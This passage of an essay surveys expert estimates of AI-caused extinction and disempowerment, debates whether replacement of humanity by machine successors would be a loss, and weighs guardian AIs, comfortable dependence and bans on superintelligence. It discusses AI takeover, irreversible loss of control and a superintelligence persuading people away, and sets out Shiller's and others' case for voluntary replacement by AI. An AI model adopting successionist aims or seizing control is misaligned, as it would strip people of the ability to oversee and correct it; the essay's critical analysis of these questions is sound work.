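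Combining extinction with disempowerment also hides differences in what researchers expect. A researcher who expects a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 9 per cent chance that people live comfortably under the control of machines would answer 10 per cent. A colleague who expects a 10 per cent chance of extinction and no chance that people survive under machine control would give the same answer, even though the two disagree about how people should prepare.

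The institute's question excludes slow decline and disempowerment that people survive, but it includes disasters that would leave more than seven billion people alive. In the institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction separately. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave about 2 and 0.4 per cent respectively. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses the word "catastrophe" more loosely still, for any event that causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

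Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers in 2024 and only about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a nearly identical question was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent at a public event at Harvard, where the audience chose to come. By contrast, Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question, though someone who considers extinction quite possible may still worry more about other problems, such as fake videos.

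Individual researchers have given higher figures, often with conditions that headlines omit. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also gives an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no timeframe, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X that the risk within the next decade was above 10 per cent. In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. People might survive such a loss of control, so his warning is not an estimate of extinction risk.

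The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, but forecasters can still say what would raise or lower the risk. The institute's experts gave a median risk of catastrophe by 2100 that was five times as high in their rapid-progress scenario as in their slow one. AI is merely a capable assistant in the slow scenario. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, which is roughly what labour obsolescence would require.

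## Whether replacement by machine successors would be a loss

Surveys of AI risk treat human extinction as a catastrophe, and most people would agree. A few philosophers and technologists would disagree if machines carried on in our place. Whether they are right depends on what would be bad about the end of humanity, and two imaginary cases help to separate the possible answers.

In the first case, the massacre, a superintelligence kills everyone in an afternoon and then builds a flourishing machine civilisation. In the second, the quiet ending, everyone freely decides to have no more children. The last people live long, comfortable lives among friendly machines, and after about a century only the machines remain.

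### Four things that could be wrong with extinction

| Possible wrong | Massacre | Quiet ending |
|---|---|---|
| People die early, in pain or in fear | Yes, about 8.3 billion of them | No |
| Future people never get to live | Yes | Yes |
| Projects that need future people fail | Yes | Perhaps, and the people who care about them live to see it |
| The world loses humanity, which was valuable for its own sake | Yes | Yes |

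Flourishing machines would not make up for what the 8.3 billion people alive today would lose, but they might make up for the other losses by living in place of future people, continuing human projects, or even counting as a new form of humanity.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), thinks that only harm to existing people can make extinction wrong. She is a contractualist, so she thinks, roughly, that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any rule that allowed it. People who never exist can't reject anything, and no individual could object to the loss of civilisation in itself. The remaining grounds for objection are death, suffering and psychological trauma. On this view the massacre is a terrible wrong however well the machines do afterwards, and the quiet ending wrongs nobody unless it distresses the people who live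 through it.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) calls positions like this equivalence views, because on them extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. People with further-loss views think that the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think that this absence would be an improvement.

### Whether people who are never born lose anything

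On the total view, a world is better the more wellbeing it contains, so every extra happy life improves it. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. A person who is never born is not worse off, because they never exist.

The total view can favour replacement even if each digital mind has much less wellbeing than a person. Humanity uses roughly 2,400 watts of power per person. If a digital mind could run on 100 watts, the power that now supports one person would support 24 digital minds. If each had only a tenth of a person's wellbeing, together they would have 2.4 times as much as the person they replaced. Taken strictly, the total view could therefore approve of replacement even if it were carried out by massacre.

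*Eigenism* (2026) presents this sort of result as a reason to give up utilitarianism. It proposes that wellbeing matters morally only when it is connected to a community, so millions of near-identical copies would add little. This view would avoid endorsing the takeover by barely contented machines, but it also seems to make a hermit's happiness count for less than anyone else's. Ranking worlds by average wellbeing would avoid endorsing the takeover too, but Handfield notes in *A good exit* that the average view can favour adding one miserable person over adding many modestly happy people.

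Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to Finneron-Burns that nothing in her moral theory stops possible people from having a claim to exist. If they are right, possible machine minds might have the same claim, so the argument may not give much reason to favour humans over machines.

Humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, because the stars will burn out. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, concludes that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when this happens. Some generation has to be the last. But every person has to die, and it is still usually better to die at eighty than at twenty, because of the good years in between. If extra generations of happy people make the world better, a later extinction is better for the same reason. Lenman's conclusion is much more plausible to someone who denies that extra lives add value.

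Handfield points out an asymmetry that favours delaying humanity's end even on a person-affecting view. If humanity lasts one more generation, the people who would have been last are spared that misfortune. Their children suffer it instead, but those children would not otherwise have existed. He still thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, so some distant generation may face a painful conflict between those reasons and its own attachments.

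### The argument for machine successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward, shares Moravec's view of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He says that people guide their children but don't control them forever. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence operates and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. Even if he is right, that is no reason to welcome succession. Most people still take care to avoid fatal accidents, although they know that they will die eventually.

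Daniel Faggella, who writes about AI and its future, goes further. He thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, according to Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026).

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the most careful version of the argument. It has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
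2. Those minds could have much better lives than people do, and use fewer resources.
3. What a mind is made of, and which species it belongs to, make no difference to how much its life matters.
4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so at a small cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Replacement would cost the people alive at the time fairly little.

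Shiller concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to the machines. He defends only a voluntary extinction, in which nobody is forced to do anything or asked to commit suicide, and people can still have children if they wish. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do but does not say that refusing would be wrong.

Shiller supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution shaped people to survive, not to be happy. People age, want things they can't have and are cruel to one another, and a designer could leave all of that out of machine successors. When critics object that a life without struggle would be shallow, Shiller answers that designers could build in some struggle, and that the amount people now face, including diseases such as cancer, is unlikely to be exactly right.

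Another objection is that medicine and genetics could perfect people instead. Shiller expects repairing an evolved body to be harder than designing a new mind, and notes that even perfected people would need farmland. But machines that could spread through the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving people the Earth. A strict total utilitarian would still want the Earth for the machines, but anyone who thinks humanity has even a little value of its own would let people keep it.

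### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

Bostrom has called a technologically advanced future society with no conscious members "a Disneyland without children". Its machines might write symphonies that nobody would consciously hear. Unless art and knowledge have value even when nobody experiences them, replacement by such machines would be just as bad as extinction with no successors.

Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious and argues for this only briefly, in a footnote. Artificial parts can increasingly do the work of neurons, so a machine made of such parts in the right arrangement would act as people do, and he thinks it would probably feel as they do too. This argument is fairly good for a machine copied from a brain but much weaker for language models, which learned to write like people without having anything like a human brain. They would talk about feelings whether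 or not they had any, because the writing they learned from is full of such talk.

In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time and no obvious technical barrier to building one. But they assumed for the sake of argument that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which some scientists and philosophers deny.

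Someone unsure whether replacement would be a loss can recommend waiting, though waiting is possible only while people still control what happens. If a machine civilisation could last a billion years, starting it a century later would shorten its life by one ten-millionth. Even a total utilitarian should accept that delay if the extra research raised the chance of conscious, happy successors by more than that. Bostrom made a similar argument about space settlement in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

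### What the successors would want

Conscious successors could still have worthless aims. They might, for example, take enormous delight in counting grains of sand. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters should be satisfied with this. Susan Wolf would presumably call their lives meaningless, as she does the life of a Sisyphus drugged to enjoy rolling his stone. The machines might not even be happy, since competition could favour minds that work hard over minds that enjoy themselves. If they suffered badly enough, replacement would be worse than leaving the planet empty.

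Shiller's successors avoid these problems because somebody designs them with care, whereas an AI that seized control in a massacre would have goals that nobody chose. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) warns that advocates often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it.

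Comparing AI successors to children makes this slide easier. But a daughter inherits much of her nature from her parents, so they rarely have to wonder whether she will be capable of love, whereas nobody yet knows how deeply AI systems absorb human values from the writing they learn from. Parents who want a daughter to do well also don't normally promise to have no other children.

### Whether better lives justify replacement

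For anyone who believes people have rights, the quality of the successors' lives does not justify the massacre, just as a hospital may not kill a patient to free the bed for someone who would enjoy life more.

A quiet extinction is harder to condemn. Shiller defends his fourth premise with cases like climate change. Suppose a generation burns coal so that it can have cheaper holidays, and leaves its descendants a much hotter planet. A different energy policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so after a century or so none of the same people would exist. The descendants therefore can't say that the coal made them worse off. Most people still think the coal-burners acted badly, which suggests that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good reason to condemn making the future worse but excuse passing up a chance to make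 it much better at little sacrifice.

This is a strong reply to a strict person-affecting view, but it doesn't show how much a better future should weigh against other things people care about. Shiller compares his conclusion to the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life. Shiller's reasoning implies that a couple who could have a child of their own have good reason to carry an embryo from strangers with much better genes instead. Most couples would refuse, and few people would think worse of them. Shiller would agree that they are free to refuse, but a reason that nearly every couple could decently ignore seems a weak basis for ending a species.

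### Projects that need a future

Shiller's fifth premise, that people would lose little by being replaced, conflicts with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's lectures, published as *The Afterlife* (2012). Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the people who go on living after one's own death. London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* describes his two thought experiments. In one, you learn that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after you die of natural causes. In the other, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so no more children are born, but nobody dies early.

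Scheffler predicts that the prospect of human extinction would deeply dismay most people, and that they would lose confidence that much of what they do is worth doing. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment that may take fifty years to find would have an obvious reason to stop. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists political activism, better infrastructure and protecting the environment among the projects that would suffer, and possibly also art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex. People cope fairly well with knowing that they themselves will die, so if Scheffler is right, they depend on the survival of strangers more than they realise.

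The infertility case is close to the quiet ending, but nobody in it has a choice and no machines take over. People who had freely decided to be the last generation would presumably be less upset than people who had just learned that they were. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that human-like machines could provide the afterlife that Scheffler thinks people need. A historian who wants readers in 2300 might be content with machine readers if they were curious about the past, but she would have less reason to be content if the machines kept her book only as training data. A father who wanted grandchildren would probably not see a machine as a substitute.

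Scheffler's claim that people would be dismayed is also only a prediction. Many childless people lead meaningful lives, although they live in a world full of other people's children. By the time replacement was possible, machines might already be doing the cancer research, in which case the scientist would have lost that project anyway. The remaining projects would be mostly personal, such as raising a family or passing on a craft, and these would be the hardest for machine heirs to continue.

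Lenman thinks the timing of extinction doesn't matter from an impersonal standpoint, but he agrees that people have good personal reasons to want successors. He compares the last generation to a couple who had planned to have children and discover that they can't. He thinks the wish is reasonable but can give way to other concerns, for example if the children would have terrible lives. Handfield considers this kind of loss the most powerful reason for keeping the species going. The loss would mainly affect the last few generations, since projects need people to continue them for a good while but not forever.

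### Attachment to one's own kind

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns asks what would have to survive for humanity to survive. She imagines a virus that destroys people's ability to reason but leaves their bodies healthy. The species would still exist, but most people would say that humanity was over, so human abilities must be part of what they value. If abilities were all that mattered, however, humanity could continue without any humans. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new moral agents that people created. By these definitions, a good machine successor would count as humanity.

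Finneron-Burns rejects this. She thinks humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Who composes music may not matter from the universe's point of view, but people care that humans do it. On her account, a world of brilliant machines without people is no better than ordinary extinction. This view is compatible with her earlier paper, because people can lose something they value without anyone wronging them.

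Shiller regards this attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. But a racist treats existing people worse than they deserve, whereas a couple who have a baby instead of building a machine mistreat nobody. A mother who pulls her own child out of a fire first isn't claiming that other children matter less. Loyalty to humans can similarly justify keeping humanity going, but not torturing conscious machines or denying them every right.

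Shiller is willing to keep a token number of people in small communities, for the sake of diversity. That would satisfy somebody who values humanity as a conservationist values gorillas. The species would also survive, so his argument supports a much smaller human population more firmly than it supports extinction. People who want grandchildren would still object if the communities had no room for them.

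### How many people want this

There seems to be no good survey of how many people would welcome replacement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, identified six speakers who argued that AI would make humans obsolete and succeed them. It classed their arguments as pessimistic, so they are little evidence that people would welcome this outcome. Shapiro, who once favoured replacement himself, calls its advocates a growing but still small group. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also says support is growing, but notes that some advocates, including Faggella, explicitly oppose destroying people.

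Some very influential people appear to hold this view. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for worrying about humanity's survival. Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, although one sentence doesn't establish that he did. Altman used the same image in 2017 to describe one of two possible outcomes. He has since said that OpenAI wants to build tools that help people and "not entities to replace them", according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

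Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), a hostile account of the British philosopher Nick Land's work, reports that he takes joy in the thought that nothing human will survive the near future. Land does not share Shiller's concern for the successors' wellbeing, so the two want similar outcomes for almost unrelated reasons.

Estimates of support also depend on who counts as an advocate. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres argues that the usual label obscures a larger group in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to replace the biological species, but want to become those posthumans themselves. Others are merely resigned to machine rule. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a leading AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule people permanently and disliked the idea, but preferred it to everyone dying.

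Kulveit's explanation of why the view spreads begins with people like this employee. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete and uneasy about opposing something that looks like progress. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of these tensions, because builders can then see themselves as heroes and humanity's replacement as a victory. The belief also draws on ideas that people already respect, such as the fight against prejudice. Chatbots may help spread it, since some persuade users that the chatbot is conscious and deserves rights.

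This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no data showing that this kind of tension drives the belief, and someone could hold it because Shiller's argument convinced them. A comforting belief can also be true. Kulveit accepts that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not refuting it, and gives his objections separately. One is that people are still far from the limits of their wisdom and should improve it before making an irreversible choice. Another is that most people want their children to inherit the world, so replacement would in practice require force or trickery.

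The second objection makes the quiet ending very unlikely. Every couple on Earth would have to agree to it, and the Amish, for example, would not. Their population would keep growing, and they would have plenty of empty farmland to buy. Machines could replace humanity completely only if someone stopped that growth.

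## Whether these futures could coexist and last

The Amish have lived beside richer neighbours for generations, but those neighbours are no cleverer, and the same courts and police protect both. If some of the neighbours became posthuman and others lived idly on income from machines, all three groups might still coexist, but something would have to stop the strongest from taking whatever they wanted.

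### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) ends with a plan for how people who want different lives could share a world. Nozick doubted that any single society could be best for all of Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. His utopia would be a framework in which people can start, join and leave communities, and nobody may force an ideal on anyone else. A community could forbid cars or private property, because members who disliked the rules could go elsewhere.

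Nozick supported this with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and everyone in that world can leave to create their own. A group won't keep a member who takes more than she adds, and a member will leave if another group would give her more. Each person therefore ends up with roughly what her presence is worth to the others. Nozick expected real communities to compete for members in a similar way, though less perfectly.

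This protection weakens once human labour is obsolete, because the freedom to leave a bad village helps someone only if a better one will take them. A carpenter can bargain with a village that needs her work, but posthumans with robots would gain nothing from it and would admit her only if they liked her company. Ordinary people might still want her as a neighbour.

The framework also needs someone to keep the peace, guarantee that people can leave their communities, and protect the weak. Among groups of similar strength, a police force or an alliance can stop an aggressor. Once posthumans can overpower everyone else, only other posthumans or a superintelligence could hold them back, so people would depend for protection on the kinds of beings that most threatened them. Nozick allowed communities to win converts by persuasion. A superintelligence that could talk almost anyone into almost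 anything could therefore empty a village without using force or breaking his rules, so the peacekeeper would have to police persuasion too.

People can leave only if they have somewhere to go, know about it and can afford to live there. A young villager who moved to the enhanced world would need an income and probably some enhancements. A posthuman who tired of her new mind would need a way to change it back. An upload would need another computer to run on. If Ruth's employer owns the hardware, her copies can't leave unless the law gives them hardware of their own.

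Protecting the weak means looking inside communities. The blog post *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* attributes the high birth rates of groups like the Amish to keeping women at home and poorly educated. That can't be the whole explanation, because birth rates have also fallen in countries where few women have jobs. Still, a woman who could not support herself outside her community is less free to leave than Nozick's framework assumes. Digital minds would be even harder to protect, since a cruel owner could run thousands of them on a computer at home. To stop him, a guardian would have to inspect every powerful computer, and such extensive surveillance is hard to reconcile with a framework meant to leave people alone.

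### How slower ways of life lose ground

Even if groups live together peacefully, their shares of the world's resources may change. Suppose one group starts with 1 per cent of all resources and its holdings grow by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else's grow by 2 per cent. The faster-growing group would own half of everything after about 470 years and 99 per cent after about 940. For the difference in growth to last that long, each generation must pass its way of life on to the next. The result matters most if the groups want some of the same things, such as land, energy or political power.

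Simple communities may sometimes grow faster than others. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Robin Hanson argues that falling birth rates will probably end when selection favours groups that have many children and keep them apart from the surrounding culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his forecast that innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years and that the descendants of groups like the Amish will take hundreds of years to repopulate the Earth. Hanson concludes in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* that anyone who hopes to influence that world will mostly need those groups' consent. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* mentions another strategy, which is to found new groups that keep most modern values but have large families and resist outside influence.

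Hanson's forecast depends on innovation stopping before machines can replace people. The Amish population doubles in about 21 years. If the number of AI workers doubled every year, it would grow about two million times over in the same period. Large families would therefore let an enclave outgrow its human neighbours, but not the AI workers competing with it for land.

Idle owners of capital would lose ground more comfortably. Suppose an idle owner and an AI-run company start with equal fortunes that earn 5 per cent a year. The company reinvests everything, while the owner spends enough that her fortune grows by only 3 per cent a year. After a century she is 19 times as rich but holds only about an eighth of their combined wealth. This relative disempowerment matters most if the company competes with her for land or lobbies against the taxes that support her neighbours.

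Posthumans look better placed to compete, but they might have to give up what made enhancement worthwhile. In a 2025 talk on this problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes that human labour won't be able to compete, but thinks human values still might, because AI systems could earn money and fight on people's behalf. The hopeful view, which he takes from Paul Christiano, is that people with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. A woman who wants concert halls and a machine whose goal is paper clips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally built.

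Carlsmith suspects this is wrong. Decent competitors may refuse to lie or steal, have fragile human bodies to protect, and stop to consider whether they are doing the right thing. The worst rivals would be what he calls locusts, beings that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Locusts might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. Competition among posthumans could be less dramatic. If one edits out her love of music to work longer, the others must do the same or fall behind. Carlsmith worries that competition might eventually eliminate even consciousness.

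He allows that a world of locusts could have some value, because they would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. He is less hopeful that it would contain pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak.

### What could protect them

Property rights are the simplest protection. An enclave that owns its valley doesn't have to grow to keep it, because its neighbours can't take the land merely by finding a more productive use for it. AI companies would also want secure property rights in their dealings with one another, and might hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing people. But strong groups have often respected one another's property while taking land from weaker ones. The United States, for example, signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. Taxes are a less obvious danger, since a community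 with little cash may have to sell its land if the tax rises with the land's value.

A guardian could enforce property rights even against the strongest. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a forum post, takes this idea much further ("fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast). It proposes that anyone alive today should be able to move to a galaxy where a guardian AI bans AGI forever and otherwise leaves people alone. They would wake on a planet as much like the present Earth as possible. Nothing outside could affect them, and they probably couldn't see out. Ideally, each person would make the choice as they were before AGI, so that no machine could talk them into or out of moving.

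This arrangement would keep outsiders away, but it would do little to protect the weak or help anyone who wanted to leave. The guardian would not step in if the galaxy's government became fascist or tortured people, and children born there might never learn what lay beyond it. Residents would also depend on the guardian always remaining more capable than they were. Softer versions include a ban that ends after 100 or 1,000 years, and letting each person split into two copies, one for each world. One reader objected that humanity would lose its unity if it were split among a million or a billion galaxies. The post's author doubts that a self-improving AI would honour the arrangement. The proposal is mainly meant to show how much people are asking for when they trust an AI to look after them indefinitely.

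Such an arrangement would at least need only a small part of the available space. The post estimates that there are about ten reachable galaxies for every person alive. If each person controlled only a thousandth of an equal share, a hundred people could pool their shares to get one galaxy. But someone would have to reserve it before the fastest groups arrived. A group that started with one galaxy would need only 37 doublings to hold all the reachable galaxies, although the speed of light would make the later doublings extremely slow. Nobody knows whether a settled galaxy could defend itself, though Carlsmith is struck by how many people confidently tell him that it could.

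Coordination works best when everyone dislikes where competition is heading. Two posthumans who would both rather spend their evenings on music can agree to limit their working hours, provided each can check on the other. Locusts would never agree because they want only fast growth, so the others would have to ban their creation or stop them while they were weak. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need some constraint of this kind, but he compares it to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. A power strong enough to prevent every dangerous competitor could also block harmless experiments, and any mistake in its rules might last as long as it stayed in control.

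### Piper and Hanania on comfortable dependence

People who rely on a guardian they can't dismiss live in comfortable dependence, however kindly it treats them. In November 2026, two writers disagreed about whether that would be good enough. In *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper complained that AI might make the economy grow a thousandfold and yet "there is not all that much that most of us can look forward to". She thought that AI so powerful ought to let people build a world they were eager to live in. Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, answered that people had never had control, and told critics to stop demanding the impossible.

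A reader commenting on *There is no red line*, another forum post, makes a short historical case for a view like Hanania's. The reader argues that foragers were at the mercy of disease and drought, farmers had to obey bullies who offered them protection, and people today waste much of their freedom on worry and screens.

Hanania's point is largely right as history. Nobody in 1348 could stop the plague, and no voter today steers the world economy. But people who can't control history can still control a good deal of their own lives. A medieval peasant decided how carefully to weed his field, and his children ate better or worse as a result. His rulers could also lose power, whereas a superintelligence that didn't need people could rule permanently. Hanania's point is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks humanity has been steering its future, but a poor one to someone who wants to keep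 the chance of changing rulers.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues that this chance matters because agency lets people "set and pursue every other value". People who were rich but lacked agency would have to hope that whoever was in charge kept wanting for them what they wanted for themselves. Boudreaux also worries that people could lose agency gradually, without any clear moment at which to object.

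Respekt's *Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly* presents the trade as a thought experiment. Americans can press a button that makes China the world's first hyperpower, so advanced that they only vaguely understand what happens there. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and long, luxurious lives, perhaps without work, but they can never take control back. Plenty of people would refuse, even though few of them influence foreign policy now. That suggests people value living in a country that governs itself, as well as their own share of power. But refusal is easier in this example because control goes to a rival, and a mother who could not afford her son's medicine might readily press the button.

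Some people would hand over much more. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) reports that Scott Alexander has written that people who had a superintelligence of godlike ability and benevolence should just ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Zhou rejects this. Alexander's advice is less alarming than it sounds, because a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would know how much people like making decisions and would presumably leave them plenty to make. But people might not be able to check its benevolence beforehand, and could do nothing if they were wrong about it.

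Piper argues that people could do better than comfortable dependence, not that they should stay poor. Whether Hanania is right to call such demands impossible therefore depends largely on what alternatives exist. Many people in the industry seem to have decided that there are none. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, whose author does not speak for the company, uses that phrase for a widespread but mostly unspoken expectation that human primacy will end. Soon after moving to San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

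### Keeping the choice open

Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* that every plan he knows of for avoiding a handover to AI, except not building superintelligence, is either just as bad or too unstable to last.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets out how governments could prevent it. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would forbid systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Governments would require companies to report how much computing they use, and would cap the amount used for training and running AI. Security features built into the chips could help enforce the caps. Developers of the most dangerous systems would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had been careful, and show that a system was safe and controllable before building it.

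Companies could still make powerful tools for medicine and science. In his closing chapter, *The choice before us*, Aguirre says that even in the best case, people who handed their thinking and planning to machines would become "spoiled children". He would still let humanity choose to build superintelligence later, after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety.

Aguirre's limits would protect human control better than they would protect human wages, because a program that kept books for 50 cents an hour under a manager's supervision might well be legal. The caps on computing would also have to fall over time, because if programmers made the software twice as efficient, the same amount of computing would do twice as much.

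Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, thinks that somebody will almost certainly build superintelligence if it is possible. He found that AI developers give strikingly similar reasons to those of the scientists who built the atomic bomb despite knowing how dangerous it was. However, nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared. He warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties and inspections can therefore slow the spread of a dangerous technology. Nine countries with superintelligence would still be far too many for Aguirre's purposes, since a single uncontrolled system might be enough to end human control.

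Delaying AI is a smaller step than banning it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and rules they would need to stop later.

Supporters of a pause in AI development disagree about whether a company should stop if others won't. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that Alexander favours a global pause but opposes urging companies to stop alone. Alexander thinks that if the global pause never came, survival would depend on the companies that took safety seriously, which would already have stopped. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason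 not to stop. Alexander's argument is much weaker if even a careful company can't make a superintelligence safe.

People could also build superintelligence under rules that protect variety, such as guaranteeing every community land and every person the right to leave. They would get the new medicines and the wealth sooner, but might have only one chance to write the rules. Even "AGI-free" is hard to define. The proposal for an AGI-free galaxy leaves open whether residents could become uploads, or add machine parts to their brains until the machinery did most of the thinking, and it relies on the guardian to interpret the ban sensibly. A bad interpretation might last forever if nobody could amend the rules, but a group that gained control of any amendment procedure could use it to abolish everyone else's protection.

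### Which futures people could undo

| Future | Can people undo it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement by a drug or removable implant | Usually | Their work or friendships may have come to depend on it |
| Enhancement by genes chosen before birth | Only in part | The genes have already shaped the body and brain |
| Uploading that destroys the brain | No | There is no living brain to return to |
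| Life in an enclave | Yes, one person at a time | People who leave late may never catch up with outsiders |
| Reversion | Slowly | People must relearn lost skills and rebuild industries |
| Comfortable dependence | Only if the AI allows it | People may no longer know how to run anything |
| Unlimited competition | Less and less as time passes | The winners become too strong to restrain |
| A ban on superintelligence, or a delay | Yes, at any time | None, so a single defector could end it |
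| Extinction, with or without successors | No | Nobody is left to reverse it |

Machines that stored human DNA could in principle create new people after humans went extinct. But the machines would decide whether to do so, and the new people would have no human parents or teachers.

Comfortable dependence on AI is the hardest case for the people living in it to judge. An AI might sincerely promise to return control whenever people asked, but after three generations of leisure, people might no longer know how to run a hospital or a power station. To remain able to take control back, they would have to keep training for such jobs and sometimes do them without AI, accepting worse hospitals and more power cuts while they practised.

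## Weighing the scenarios against one another

Irreversibility matters most if people come to regret the future they end up with, and what they regret will depend on what they value. Someone who cares only about pleasure has little reason to object to comfortable dependence on AI, while someone who cares about human skill may prefer a village where neighbours still raise barns. Both would also have to decide how much risk of extinction to accept to reach the future they prefer.

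### Five futures and four standards

According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little pain. On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well if the person gets what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it. Perfectionists think people live well by developing human excellences such as knowledge, skill and friendship. Concern for existing people only is a different kind of standard, because it specifies whose lives count but not what makes them good. In the table, it means long and comfortable lives for the 8.3 billion people alive now. The other columns also count people not yet born and any conscious machines.

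The ratings are rough judgements, and they suppose that people reach each future without a disaster on the way.

| Future | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Perfectionism | Existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Very good: people live longer and can feel more | Good: people can do more of what they want, though some feel forced to keep up | Very good: people develop abilities further than anyone has before | Good: living adults benefit if the technology comes in time |
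| Simple living | Fair: company and useful work are pleasant, but illness and drudgery are not | Good if people choose it and can leave, poor if they can't | Good: crafts and mutual help flourish, though advanced science does not | Poor: living people give up medicine that might save them |
| Leisure under AI care | Very good: machines supply pleasures and prevent most pain | Fair: people get nearly everything except control | Fair: people can practise skills, but nobody needs them to | Very good: people live long, safe lives without altering their brains |
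| Extinction with successors | Anything from terrible to very good, depending on what the machines feel | Poor: most people want humanity to continue, though the machines may get what they want | Poor if excellences must be human, perhaps very good if not | Terrible after a massacre, roughly neutral if people only stop having children |
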